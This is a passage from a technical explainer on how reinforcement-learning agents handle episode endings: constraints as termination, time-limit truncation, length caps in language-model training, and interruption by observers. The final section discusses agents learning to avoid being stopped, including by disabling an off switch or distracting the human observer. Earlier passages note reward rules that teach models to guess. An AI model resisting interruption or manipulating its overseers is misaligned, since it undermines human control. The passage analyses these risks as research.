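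Most of the improvement came from the sideways stairs, where success doubled from 42.5 to 85 per cent. The first version often refused to climb them. The researchers suspect the second was more willing to explore unsafe behaviour. Survival bias may also have contributed, because a robot that stands still can keep part of its reward for speed. In the second version, standing still when told to walk is a violation.

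Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) used a depth camera in a follow-up, *SoloParkour*, and reported that the real robot cleared 85 per cent of its obstacles. In simulation, agents trained without constraints in the camera stage got further over the terrain but committed many more violations. The real robot probably drew more current than its batteries could supply, and damaged them. The researchers had not foreseen this problem, so they had set no constraint on current.

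### Stochastic decision horizons

CaT reduces violations in practice, but its formula does not make clear what constrained problem the agent is solving. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues answer this for a general version of the method in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They give each state and action a continuation probability α (alpha), which plays the role of 1 − δ. The agent receives αr in place of the reward r, and its discount factor becomes γα. In their experiments,

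α = e^(−λ × total violation),

where λ (lambda) sets the strictness and the total adds up violations of all the constraints on that step.

Suppose a simulated figure takes two steps before its task ends, with a γ of 0.9. Its reward at each step is 1 minus its effort. Its efforts are 0.4 and 0.3, so its rewards are 0.6 and 0.7. It violates limits on both steps, with an α of 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Working backwards,

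value at step 2 = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

value at step 1 = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.732.

Without violations, the figure would have earned 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 1.23. The first violation reduces both rewards, and the second reduces only the later one.

The constraint behind this calculation is on the agent's probability of surviving until an imaginary inspection at a random step. The inspection falls on step t, counting from zero, with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, so early steps are more likely than late ones. At every step up to the inspection, the agent passes an imaginary test with probability α, and it "survives" if it passes every test. The constrained problem is to maximise the reward at the inspected step, which counts only if the agent has survived, while keeping the probability of survival above a chosen level ρ (rho).

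Survival in this sense averages over time and is different from staying upright. Suppose an agent is safe for 300 steps and then violates the constraint at every step, with an α of zero. With a γ of 0.99, its survival probability is about 95 per cent, because an inspection after step 300 is unlikely. A designer who needs safety at every step would need a stronger requirement.

### A constant reward that pays for survival

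The standard way to handle such a constraint is to set a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of survival probability. If the price is η (eta), the agent maximises

reward + η × (survival probability − ρ).

Milosevic and colleagues proved that this is the same as adding η to the reward at every step before multiplying by α, except for the term −ηρ, which the agent cannot affect. η therefore works like the survival bonus that designers give to walking robots.

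The two-step example already contains such a constant, because the reward is 1 minus effort. The constant 1 adds 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.16, to the figure's return, and effort subtracts 0.428, leaving the same 0.732 as before. If the figure committed no violations, the constant would add 1.9. The formula therefore rewards the agent for surviving even when η is zero.

Milosevic and colleagues tested how strong this built-in incentive was on a simulated walker with 22 muscles. They trained some agents on the full reward and others on survival alone, without the effort term. Survival was about 69 per cent with the full reward and 68 per cent with survival alone, so removing the effort term brought no improvement. They trained each version three times and do not claim that either reached the highest possible survival.

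If the constant doesn't provide enough incentive, designers can train a second network to estimate survival and adjust η until estimated survival reaches ρ. They need only one multiplier, however many constraints they combine in α. But the main experiments kept η fixed, so they don't show how reliably designers could reach a chosen survival level.

A constant can also enter through the learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic's bonus for unpredictable actions normally includes a fixed amount per step, which has no effect on the best policy unless violations shorten the stream of rewards. In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between continuing, which gives a reward of 0.4, and an action that gives none and ends all later reward. The best policy continues about 71 per cent of the time if the software handles the fixed amount correctly, and 98 per cent if it drops it.

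### Walking with 90 muscles

The largest experiment used simulated human-like bodies with up to 90 muscles. The agents' reward was again 1 minus effort. The constraints covered walking speed, the force of each footfall, strain at the joints and the share of muscles in use.

Milosevic and colleagues compared their method with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), which repeatedly changes the weight on effort during training. They scored each gait on how closely it matched data from healthy people, with 100 as a perfect score. The table gives the best average score from three training runs and the number of simulated steps taken to reach it.

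| Muscles | Decision horizons: score | Steps | EWA: score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 75.9 | 4 million | 75.8 | 20 million |
| 22 | 70.1 | 31 million | 69.3 | 41 million |
| 90 | 62.9 | 21 million | 64.6 | 90 million |

On the 90-muscle body, the new method reached its best score after 21 million steps and EWA after 90 million. Each peak is the highest of about 500 evaluations, and the scores later declined, so chance could have moved either one. The gap therefore doesn't show that the new method learned four times as fast, and Milosevic and colleagues warn against using the step counts to measure how much training each method needs.

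Neither method used the gait score as a reward, but researchers had tuned the settings of both to improve it, so the score is weaker evidence for the new method than its stability during training. Its agents walked stably on all three bodies within about 5 to 10 million steps, while EWA's results fluctuated more during training.

### Why future rewards must not be negative

If the designers of the two-step task had left out the 1 and used minus effort as the reward, the figure would have had a reason to violate its limits, because each violation makes later effort count for less. Its return would have been −0.4 − 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.67 without violations and −0.428 with them.

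In general, a violation multiplies the total reward the agent can expect from that step onwards by α. If this total is 10, an α of 0.5 makes the agent lose 5 points, but if it is −10, the same α makes it gain 5. If the total is zero, a violation makes no difference. Designers can keep α from making violations beneficial by ensuring that no reward is negative, although occasional negative rewards are fine if the total always stays positive.

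Both methods assume non-negative rewards. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues wrote that this assumption loses no generality if rewards have a lower limit, since designers can add a constant. But the constant is also a survival bonus, so it can change which policy is best. In the follow-up with the camera, Chane-Sane and colleagues added 0.5 at every step and replaced any total below zero with zero. A robot that stood still within its limits would keep earning 0.5 per step.

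Milosevic and colleagues added 0.1 to every reward in a set of benchmark tasks where rewards can be negative. Adding 0.1 makes every reward non-negative only if none was lower than −0.1. In the Ant task, agents trained with a rival method averaged a return of about −2,300, so some rewards there were probably much lower than −0.1.

### A spacecraft that will not dock

Later researchers have applied CaT to robots that handle objects (*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, 2025) and to a legged robot for work on the Moon (*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). But making survival valuable can also keep an agent away from its goal. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues found in *SCoCaT* (2026) that CaT failed when a simulated spacecraft had to dock. The craft had to stay below 0.05 metres per second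 within half a metre of the goal, so it was most likely to break the limit there.

With CaT, a small satellite entered the docking corridor in 3.7 per cent of episodes and never completed the task. It obeyed its constraints 97.1 per cent of the time, mostly by hovering outside the corridor.

Suppose the craft earns R per step while hovering safely and G per step at the goal, where it has a δ of 0.3 on every step. With a γ of 0.99, hovering forever returns 100R and staying at the goal returns

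0.7G / (1 − 0.99 × 0.7) = 2.28G.

Hovering just outside the goal is better if its reward is more than 2.3 per cent of the reward at the goal, which agrees with the figure that Arora and colleagues give. This assumes that the craft violates the limit for as long as it is at the goal. If the craft violates the limit only on the step when it enters, hovering is better only if its reward is more than 70 per cent of the reward at the goal. That can still happen, because designers often increase the reward as the craft approaches, so the reward just outside can be nearly as large as the reward at the goal.

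Arora and colleagues added a second network that estimates how long the satellite will meet its docking conditions. Violations do not scale down this estimate, so the chance of success keeps its full weight near the goal. With this network, the satellite completed 79.4 per cent of its dockings and obeyed its constraints 94.5 per cent of the time.

### Why survival cannot stand in for a budget

A survival requirement allows some violations, as a budget does, but it doesn't limit their average cost. In an example from Milosevic and colleagues, the survival probability stays fixed while the average cost grows without limit. An agent chooses once between an action that costs nothing and one that costs M, and then incurs no further costs. The designers want a survival probability of 90 per cent, and λ is 1.

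If M is 1, the agent can take the costly action 15.8 per cent of the time, for an average cost of 0.16. If M is 10, it can take that action 10 per cent of the time, for an average cost of 1. If M is 1,000, the figure is still 10 per cent, but the average cost is 100. Survival is 90 per cent in all three cases. A cost of 10 already reduces the chance of continuing almost to zero, so a cost of 1,000 can hardly reduce it further. A budget of 25 would allow the first two policies and forbid the third.

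A continuation probability also can't depend on how much of a budget the agent has already used unless designers add the running cost to the state, as they must with hard termination.

Survival does determine the average cost in one special case, when the total cost up to the random inspection follows an exponential distribution. If the average cost is τ (tau), survival is 1/(1 + λτ). When λ is 0.2, keeping the average cost below 5 is the same as keeping survival above 50 per cent.

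Milosevic and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. The results for Ant and HalfCheetah came close to the pattern, but those for a navigation task called CarButton did not. The paper's text is inconsistent with one of its tables about Hopper. In three other tasks, unconstrained agents violated limits too rarely to show clearly whether the pattern held.

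They then trained two versions of their method, one based on soft actor-critic and the other on an algorithm called MPO. After a million steps, the MPO version was within the cost limit in six tasks and the soft actor-critic version in five. In five tasks, one of the two versions earned the highest reward of any method within the limit. In two navigation tasks, CarButton and PointGoal, both versions exceeded the limit, and their average costs were at least as high as unconstrained MPO's. After 3 million steps, the soft actor-critic version met the limit in both tasks, but its reward in CarButton was negative.

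Even where the method worked, it was hard to tune to a particular cost budget. In HalfCheetah, the soft actor-critic version averaged a cost of 975 at λ = 0.005 and 2.2 at λ = 0.05. The higher λ satisfied the limit of 25 but left most of the budget unused, and the reward fell from about 8,800 to 2,900. In CarButton, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the average cost from 0 to 143, so a stricter setting did not reliably reduce violations.

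## What goes wrong when a time limit is treated as a real ending?

If the software treats a time limit as a real ending, an agent learns that its rewards stop there and undervalues states from which it could have kept collecting rewards. The opposite mistake, treating a violation like a time limit, can remove nearly all of the penalty for the violation. Designers can avoid both mistakes by recording why each episode ended. A similar problem arises when a language model's response reaches its maximum length during training, and the evidence is mixed on whether to score such a response as a failure.

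### Two learning targets

The learning algorithm should bootstrap after a truncation but not after a termination, so the two endings need different targets. Here r is the last reward, including any termination reward, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state:

target after a termination = r

target after a truncation = r + γV(s′)

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could walk forever. With a γ of 0.99, the true value of walking is 100. The designers stop each episode after 100 steps, and the robot can't tell one step from another, so the limit cuts off one visit in 100. If the software uses r alone as the target for those visits, the learned value settles where

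V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V.

Consider a task that never ends, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. The true value of every state is 100. If training stops each episode after 100 steps and treats the stop as a real ending, an agent that can't tell how much time is left learns a single value V that satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V. The first 0.99 is the discount factor, and the second is the share of visits that the limit does not cut off. The learned value is about 50, half the true value. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the second factor becomes 0.999 and the learned value is about 91.

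This error matters for safety rules because the loss of future reward is often the main deterrent to breaking them. Suppose the robot could collect 60 points at once through a violation that ends the episode. Walking on is worth 100, so the violation is a bad choice, but an agent that values walking on at 50 would choose it. With a step reward of −1, the same error makes the agent too optimistic, and it values walking on at −50 instead of −100. If the termination reward were −60, the agent would keep walking even though ending the episode would give the higher return.

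Sun and colleagues' printed algorithm makes the reverse error of bootstrapping through a real violation. If the network values the state after a fall at 100, the target for falling is 99 instead of 0. The walking robot then seems to lose 1 point by falling instead of 100, and a termination reward of −10 would raise the apparent loss only to 11.

### When the limit is part of the task

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argues that the right target depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If a robot has to travel as far as it can in 300 steps, the limit is a real ending. But the agent needs to know how much time remains, because the same position can be worth a great deal with 100 steps left and almost nothing with one.

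The simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can wait and get nothing, or jump to the second and get 1 point. The second is a trap where it loses 1 point at every step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't see the clock can't carry out this plan, and it does best by never jumping.

Another experiment used a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move lost the agent 1 point, staying put carried no penalty, and an episode lasted at most three steps. An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could arrive in time and otherwise stayed put, while an agent that didn't know the time set off for the nearest goal even when it could not get there.

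The second agent's mistake comes from averaging two targets. In a cell that is not next to a goal, the time limit cuts off about a third of its moves, so the learned value of that cell is

V(s) = 2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × V(s′)) + 1/3 × (−1),

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. A cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 49, which gives about 31 for a cell two moves away and 20 for a cell three moves away. With unlimited time, those cells would be worth about 48 and 46. With one step left they are worth 0, because the agent can only stay put. The average is wrong in both situations.

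How much risk is worth taking also depends on the time left. In another of their tasks, a car in a slow queue starts nine places from an exit and earns 1 point for reaching it. At each step, staying in the queue gives the car a 50 per cent chance of moving up one place. Overtaking gives it an 80 per cent chance of moving up, but a 10 per cent chance of a collision, which ends the episode. When the car has one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better. When it has one place to go and unlimited time, staying in the queue is certain to work eventually, while repeated overtaking succeeds only 89 per cent of the time (assuming that the car otherwise stays where it is). Agents that knew the remaining time learned to adjust their risks to it. The others settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that differed from one training run to the next.

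Pardo and colleagues then compared agents with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, training ten agents of each type with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The clock improved both performance and stability. Agents without it often performed as well at first but then stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, they reached the time limit more often, so similar states produced increasingly inconsistent returns. Without discounting, their training often broke down altogether.

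An agent can also learn to be reckless just before the time limit. In a version of Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it some distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. Towers and colleagues make the same point with a race of a fixed number of laps. If the episode terminates at the finish line, the agent can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash moments later without being penalized for the crash. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race will go on, which is slower but safer.

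### When the limit is only a convenience for training

A robot that should walk indefinitely doesn't need to know how much time is left in an episode. Designers limit its episodes only to give it varied experience, so the agent should bootstrap whenever the limit stops an episode. In the grid with two goals, bootstrapping this way was enough for the agent to learn the best policy for unlimited time, which is always to go for the 50 points.

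Pardo and colleagues found a large effect in simulated robots. They trained Hopper and Walker2D in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million. Agents that bootstrapped at the limit did significantly better than those that treated it as final. One agent trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. The advantage was also large in a task where a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach a single target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. An agent that treats step 50 as the end has little incentive to keep the ball and cube well positioned after reaching the first target.

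Treating a time limit as a real ending can also interfere with learning from stored experience. Many algorithms keep a buffer of past steps and learn from them repeatedly. A 2017 study found that a large buffer could seriously slow learning, for example in a grid where the agent lost 1 point per step and had 200 steps to reach a goal. Pardo and colleagues reproduced that result over 30 runs. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference. They reasoned that how often an agent reaches the limit depends on its current behaviour, so old records that treat time limits as endings mislead an agent that has since improved.

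Reda and colleagues later tested bootstrapping at time limits with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator. They also found significant improvements, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the 1,000-step limit more easily than the other robots. HalfCheetah's episodes end only at the limit, so treating the limit as final mislabels every one of their endings.

The method depends on good value estimates, because any error in V(s′) carries into the target. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varied starting positions, so that the agent also learns about states it could not reach from one fixed start within the limit. Treating a time limit as a real ending may do little harm if the agent rarely reaches the limit, if its observations contain clues about the time, or if heavy discounting makes the missing rewards unimportant.

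### Why Gymnasium reports two signals

OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of the Gymnasium library, returned a single signal called "done" whenever an episode ended. A separate field recorded whether a time limit had caused the ending, but many programs ignored it and treated every ending as a termination. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* attributes this to missing documentation. On 21 July 2022, the developers checked the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a standard algorithm that learns values, and found that only one handled time limits correctly.

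From version 0.26 of Gym onwards, the interface has returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The learning target becomes

r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′),

where "terminated" is 1 after a termination and 0 otherwise, even after a truncation. The developers had considered keeping one signal and packing the extra information into it. They decided against this because old programs would have kept running without any error message, and nobody would have known to correct them. They also rejected the solution in Google's TensorFlow Agents, the correct tutorial of the four, where the environment returns a discount factor in place of "done". That would have had the same drawback, and it would have given an interface meant only for environments a say in how agents learn.

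The two signals leave designers with a decision that matters a good deal for safety rules. Towers and colleagues define truncation as an ending that depends on time, but the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* also gives a robot going out of bounds as an example. It lists a robot falling over as a termination. Suppose a robot for which continuing is worth 100 crosses a boundary, and the software stops the episode with no penalty. If the designers report a termination, the robot loses all its future reward. If they report a truncation, it loses nothing, and training gives it no reason to stay inside. Truncation suits a boundary that exists only because the laboratory is small, and termination suits one that marks a hazard. (A designer can also use truncation on purpose, to interrupt an agent without any loss of value.)

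Even with two signals, programmers can make mistakes. Software usually resets an environment as soon as an episode ends, so the recorded next state may be the start of a new episode. Bootstrapping from that state would give a robot in mid-stride the value of a robot standing at the start. *Design Decisions*, from the documentation for gxm, another environment library, explains that a correct program needs the true next state from before the reset. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes the different times at which Gymnasium can reset environments that run in parallel, behavior that changed in version 1.0.

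A recent library shows how the signals fit into a more complex algorithm. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, computes advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. For each step, the program first calculates the surprise

δ = r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′) − V(s)

and then adds a share of the next step's advantage, A′:

A = δ + γλ(1 − ended)A′.

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and "ended" is 1 after either kind of ending. Both kinds must stop the second sum, because the next advantage belongs to a different episode, but only a termination removes the value in the first. After a truncation, the user has to supply the value of the true next state. The program separately handles a third case, in which a batch of data stops partway through an episode that is still running. PufferLib 3.0, another fast library, has only a single "done" signal, so Zehnder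 could not compare its handling of truncation with the program's.

### When a language model runs out of tokens

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming. The model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and then gives an answer, which a program checks. Developers cap the length of each response to save computing time, and a response that reaches the cap usually stops before giving an answer.

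A cap on response length is a termination if the model's users will face the same limit, because learning to finish in time is then part of the task. If the cap exists only to make training cheaper, it is a truncation, because a cut-off response may have been on its way to a correct answer.

Many of these algorithms cannot bootstrap, because they have no network that estimates values. GRPO, a common one, instead has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards:

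advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Developers can score a cut-off response as a failure, leave it out of the update (masking), or reduce the reward gradually as a response approaches the limit. The model learns nothing from a masked response, whereas with bootstrapping a robot still learns from the steps before a truncation.

*DAPO* (2025), an open system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training language models, by default gave a correct answer 1 point and penalised an answer that was wrong or cut off at the length limit. The paper argues that penalising cut-off answers confuses the model, because sound reasoning can score as badly as an error merely for being long. Excluding those answers from the training updates made training more stable and raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36 per cent.

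The length penalty in *DAPO* is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 point at the limit of 20,480. Within this range, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.24 points. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores half a point. Another 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore increase the expected reward if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than about 12 percentage points. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 38 to 41 per cent, though this gain may depend on the order in which the researchers introduced their techniques.

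*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with a negative reward while training a 7-billion-parameter model at four successive limits. Masking was clearly better at about 8,000 tokens. Roughly 30 per cent of responses exceeded that limit at the start, so penalising them added a lot of noise. The benefit of masking was smaller at 16,000 tokens and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, penalising cut-off responses gave better results. The table shows percentage accuracy after the 32,000-token stage on two mathematics competitions and two versions of a programming benchmark.

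| Cut-off responses | Limit in testing | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 32,000 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Penalised | 32,000 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked | 64,000 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Penalised | 64,000 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The earlier DeepCoder project concluded that masking helps a model use a longer limit later. These figures don't support that, since the penalised model was still slightly ahead at 64,000 tokens. But most of the gaps are small. On AIME 2024, the gap at the longer limit is 0.6 points, and the paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for its scores. The 3-point lead on the newer programming benchmark is more convincing.

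The results of *DAPO* and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* are compatible if the best way to treat cut-off responses depends on how many there are. A penalty mostly punishes reasoning that needed more room when the limit cuts off many responses, but when it cuts off only a few, those are more likely to be rambling.

Masking can also encourage long responses, because it removes the penalty for reaching the length limit. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tested this on programming tasks. It masked only responses that reached the limit and were neither incorrect nor repetitive, and varied the share of these that it masked. With more masking, responses grew faster and settled closer to the limit. Accuracy reached its first peak sooner but did not rise as high as with less masking.

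Long responses may disturb training even when they finish. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed in *VL Norm* that the random variation in a model's updates grows roughly in proportion to response length. They therefore gave long responses less weight, and reported significantly better results than with either masking or the length penalty from *DAPO*. So some of the benefit of masking may come from removing the noisiest data, whether or not those responses deserved a penalty.

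### Shorter answers and harder questions

A token limit can shorten responses even without an explicit length penalty. *PAEC* (2026) describes how a limit of 3,072 tokens selects against long responses, since a model cut off before its answer can't reliably earn a reward. About a tenth of responses reached the limit at the start of training, and that share then fell. In the first stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, which had a limit of 8,000 tokens, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000 over about 600 training steps.

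Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4 to 44.6 per cent during that stage. Once the limit rose to 16,000 tokens, the model improved faster and reached 56.7 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for a model that had skipped the short stage. The paper suggests that the tight limit forced the model to reason more concisely, which left it room for harder problems later.

*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, makes a stronger claim for plain cut-offs. It used truncation as its only length penalty and reported responses more than 70 per cent shorter, with higher accuracy than all the earlier methods in its comparison. It attributes the accuracy losses in previous attempts to poor optimisation rather than the simplicity of the penalty. The training method also changed how the algorithm scales rewards, limits updates and selects questions, so the cut-off alone does not explain the accuracy.

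A model's responses can get shorter during training for reasons other than the limit. *GlyphBench* (2026) trained a language model in its own set of environments and then tested it on separate reasoning problems, with responses capped at about 32,000 tokens. Training reduced the share of cut-off responses from 22.6 to 6.5 per cent and the average length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, while accuracy rose. The model may have needed fewer steps because it had become better at solving problems. Separating the effect of improved skill from that of pressure to finish would require training runs that differ only in how they score cut-off responses.

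A limit also affects some questions much more than others. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a cap of 4,096 tokens cut off 90 per cent of a small model's responses to hard logic puzzles and 25 per cent of its responses to easy ones. If developers score every cut-off response as a failure, they mostly penalise long reasoning on the problems that seem to need it.

GRPO's reward scaling can make this worse. Suppose the model gives four answers to a hard question, all of them wrong, and one is long enough to lose an extra half point. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −1.5. After scaling, the long answer has an advantage of −1.73 and the others have 0.58. A single correct answer among three wrong ones would get +1.73. The algorithm therefore discourages the long answer as strongly as it would encourage a rare success, although only its length distinguishes it from the others. *DAPO* avoids this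 by discarding questions on which every answer is wrong or every answer is right.

The timing of a length penalty matters too, as it does for the penalties that stop clumsy robots from practising. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models to multiply lists of numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus an amount proportional to the response's length. The penalty led to short, correct answers when the model had already been through 50,000 rounds of ordinary training, but it made reinforcement learning fail when applied to a model from an earlier point in training. Without a penalty, a model taken after 5,000 rounds had learned to solve the task, but almost entirely through long responses. The penalty probably discouraged the only method that worked for a model at that stage.

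Some developers penalize responses that exceed the length limit more than wrong answers. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an overlong one. Under this rule, a model about to reach the limit scores at least a point more by guessing, even if the guess is wrong. If wrong and overlong responses scored the same, guessing would help only when the guess had a chance of being right. An automatic checker cannot distinguish such a guess from a considered answer, so the rule may reduce cut-offs partly by teaching the model to guess.

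Gradual penalties are still used. In *ReSPO* (2026), the penalty starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches 1 point at the response limit, where a correct answer earns nothing. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) extends the penalty from *DAPO* to agents that work over several turns and have different budgets. It gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, a gap half as large as in *DAPO*, so it halves the penalty to keep the same balance between finishing the task and staying within the budget.

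An agent with a varying budget can adapt only if it knows the budget or can work it out, just as the car in the queue had to know the time remaining. But an agent that knows its budget also has a reason to take more risks as the budget runs out. If a wrong answer scores no worse than an unfinished one, the agent can maximize its reward by skipping a final check to submit in time, much as a car with one step left can by overtaking.

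## What does an agent learn when an outside observer stops it?

An agent that loses its future rewards when someone stops it learns to avoid being stopped. It may do this by behaving as the observer wants or, if it can, by disabling the off switch. Some learning algorithms instead train the agent to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to resist an interruption, but it also doesn't learn from interruptions what people object to.

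*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch them from outside. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting and 1 for bringing in a box. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for fetching to 0.5 (ignoring the time spent going outside), so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers value fetching more.

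The robot shouldn't learn to stay inside, because it did nothing wrong by going out. But if a passenger stops a self-driving car because it keeps swerving, the designers probably want the car to swerve less.

### Inferring what the observer dislikes

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer like the passenger. In their Termination MDP, each action has a hidden cost that represents how much the observer dislikes it. The costs add up during the episode, and at each step the observer stops the agent with probability

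1 / (1 + e^−(total cost − b)),

where b sets how patient the observer is. This is a logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 as the total cost grows. After a stop, the agent receives zero reward for the rest of the episode.

In the experiments, b was 6. If each coin the agent collects has a cost of 1, the chance of being stopped at each step is 0.25 per cent with no coins, 4.7 per cent with three and 50 per cent with six. Over 30 steps, the chance is 7 per cent with no coins and 77 per cent with three. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

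The agent estimates the costs by finding the values that make the observed pattern of stops most probable. Steps without a stop are also evidence. If the agent often changes lanes without being stopped, for example, lane changes probably have a low cost. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it in the same situation. The costs are harder to learn if the observer stops the agent almost at once or hardly ever, because one more mistake then makes little difference to the chance of a stop.

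The agent adds its estimate of the total cost to its description of the state, and values an action as

reward + (1 − chance of a stop) × value of what follows.

The term in brackets is a continuation probability, as in *CaT*, but the agent has to infer it from the observer's behaviour. For an agent with no costs and *b* = 6, this probability is 0.9975, though the paper mistakenly gives the chance of a stop as the discount factor. The practical version trains three networks to estimate costs and uses the lowest estimate, so the agent keeps trying actions whose cost is uncertain.

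### Backseat Driver

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method in a driving game called Backseat Driver. The agent drives on an endless five-lane road and earns 0.1 at each step for every visible car behind it. It can change lanes or stay in its lane, and hitting another car ends the episode. In one test, collecting coins could lead a simulated observer to stop the agent. The agent could see the coins but had to learn from the stops to avoid them.

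In another test, five people watched recordings of agents that ranged from random to expert and stopped them when the driving became uncomfortable. They often objected to an agent switching back and forth between lanes for no apparent reason. Their 512 stops served as training data for a model that predicted when a person would intervene. This model then stopped new agents during training, so those agents never interacted with a person.

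The researchers also used four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with simulated observers. In Breakout, for example, the observer disliked the paddle being at either edge of the screen. The table shows average total reward over five training runs, excluding any penalties. A stop penalty is a fixed loss for each stop, and a cost penalty is a loss at every step proportional to the estimated costs.

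| Task | Plain method | Plain, stop penalty | Learned costs | Learned costs, stop penalty | Learned costs, cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Driving, human data | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

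Learning the costs raised the reward on the human data from 4.9 to 8.3. A simple stop penalty reached 7.4 without learning any costs, and the difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between training runs. The coin test gives better evidence for learning the costs, though the paper's claim that this method doubled the reward of the best alternative doesn't match its table, which lists 8.7 and 5.9.

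Added penalties had mixed effects. The cost penalty gave the highest reward in three tasks but reduced the reward in Breakout by almost three-quarters. (According to the paper's text, penalties made little difference in the human test, but its table shows a rise from 8.3 to 11.8.) In theory, a penalty can't increase the reward of an agent that already earns as much as possible. The gains therefore suggest that the agents had not fully learned the task, and that penalties sometimes made learning easier.

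### Are avoiding a stop and earning reward the same goal?

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that the two goals are aligned, though they may seem to conflict, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more reward. In their model, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the agent never gains by being stopped. If a car instead lost points at each step, it could lose fewer by swerving until the passenger stopped it, and its cost estimates would indicate which manoeuvres the passenger disliked most.

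Even when rewards are positive, the agent will risk a stop if it gains more than it expects to lose. It can also spread out its offences. The simulated observer in the driving game counted only the agent's last 30 decisions, so an agent could collect a few coins, wait and then collect some more.

The claim also assumes that the agent cannot influence the observer. The model gives each action a fixed cost, regardless of why the observer responds to it. If a car could distract its passenger after a near miss, stops would become rarer, and the agent would infer that distraction has a negative cost. It would infer the same about driving smoothly to make up for the near miss, because both reduce the chance of a stop. The agents in Backseat Driver could only choose lanes, so the experiments didn't test this.

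An agent that learns what observers accept doesn't necessarily learn what is safe. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that a passenger may stop a car because its driving looks dangerous, even when it is safe. They also warn that agents could learn biased preferences, or that people could deliberately mislead them.

### Penalising interventions

Designers can also penalize the agent for the intervention itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes SAILR, a method in which software overrides dangerous actions during training. The method needs a backup policy that is likely to be safe, even if it earns little reward. Before each action, the software estimates the chance of eventual failure if the agent goes ahead, and the chance if the backup policy acts instead. If the agent's action is riskier by more than a set threshold,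 the backup policy takes over. The learning algorithm records this as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1.

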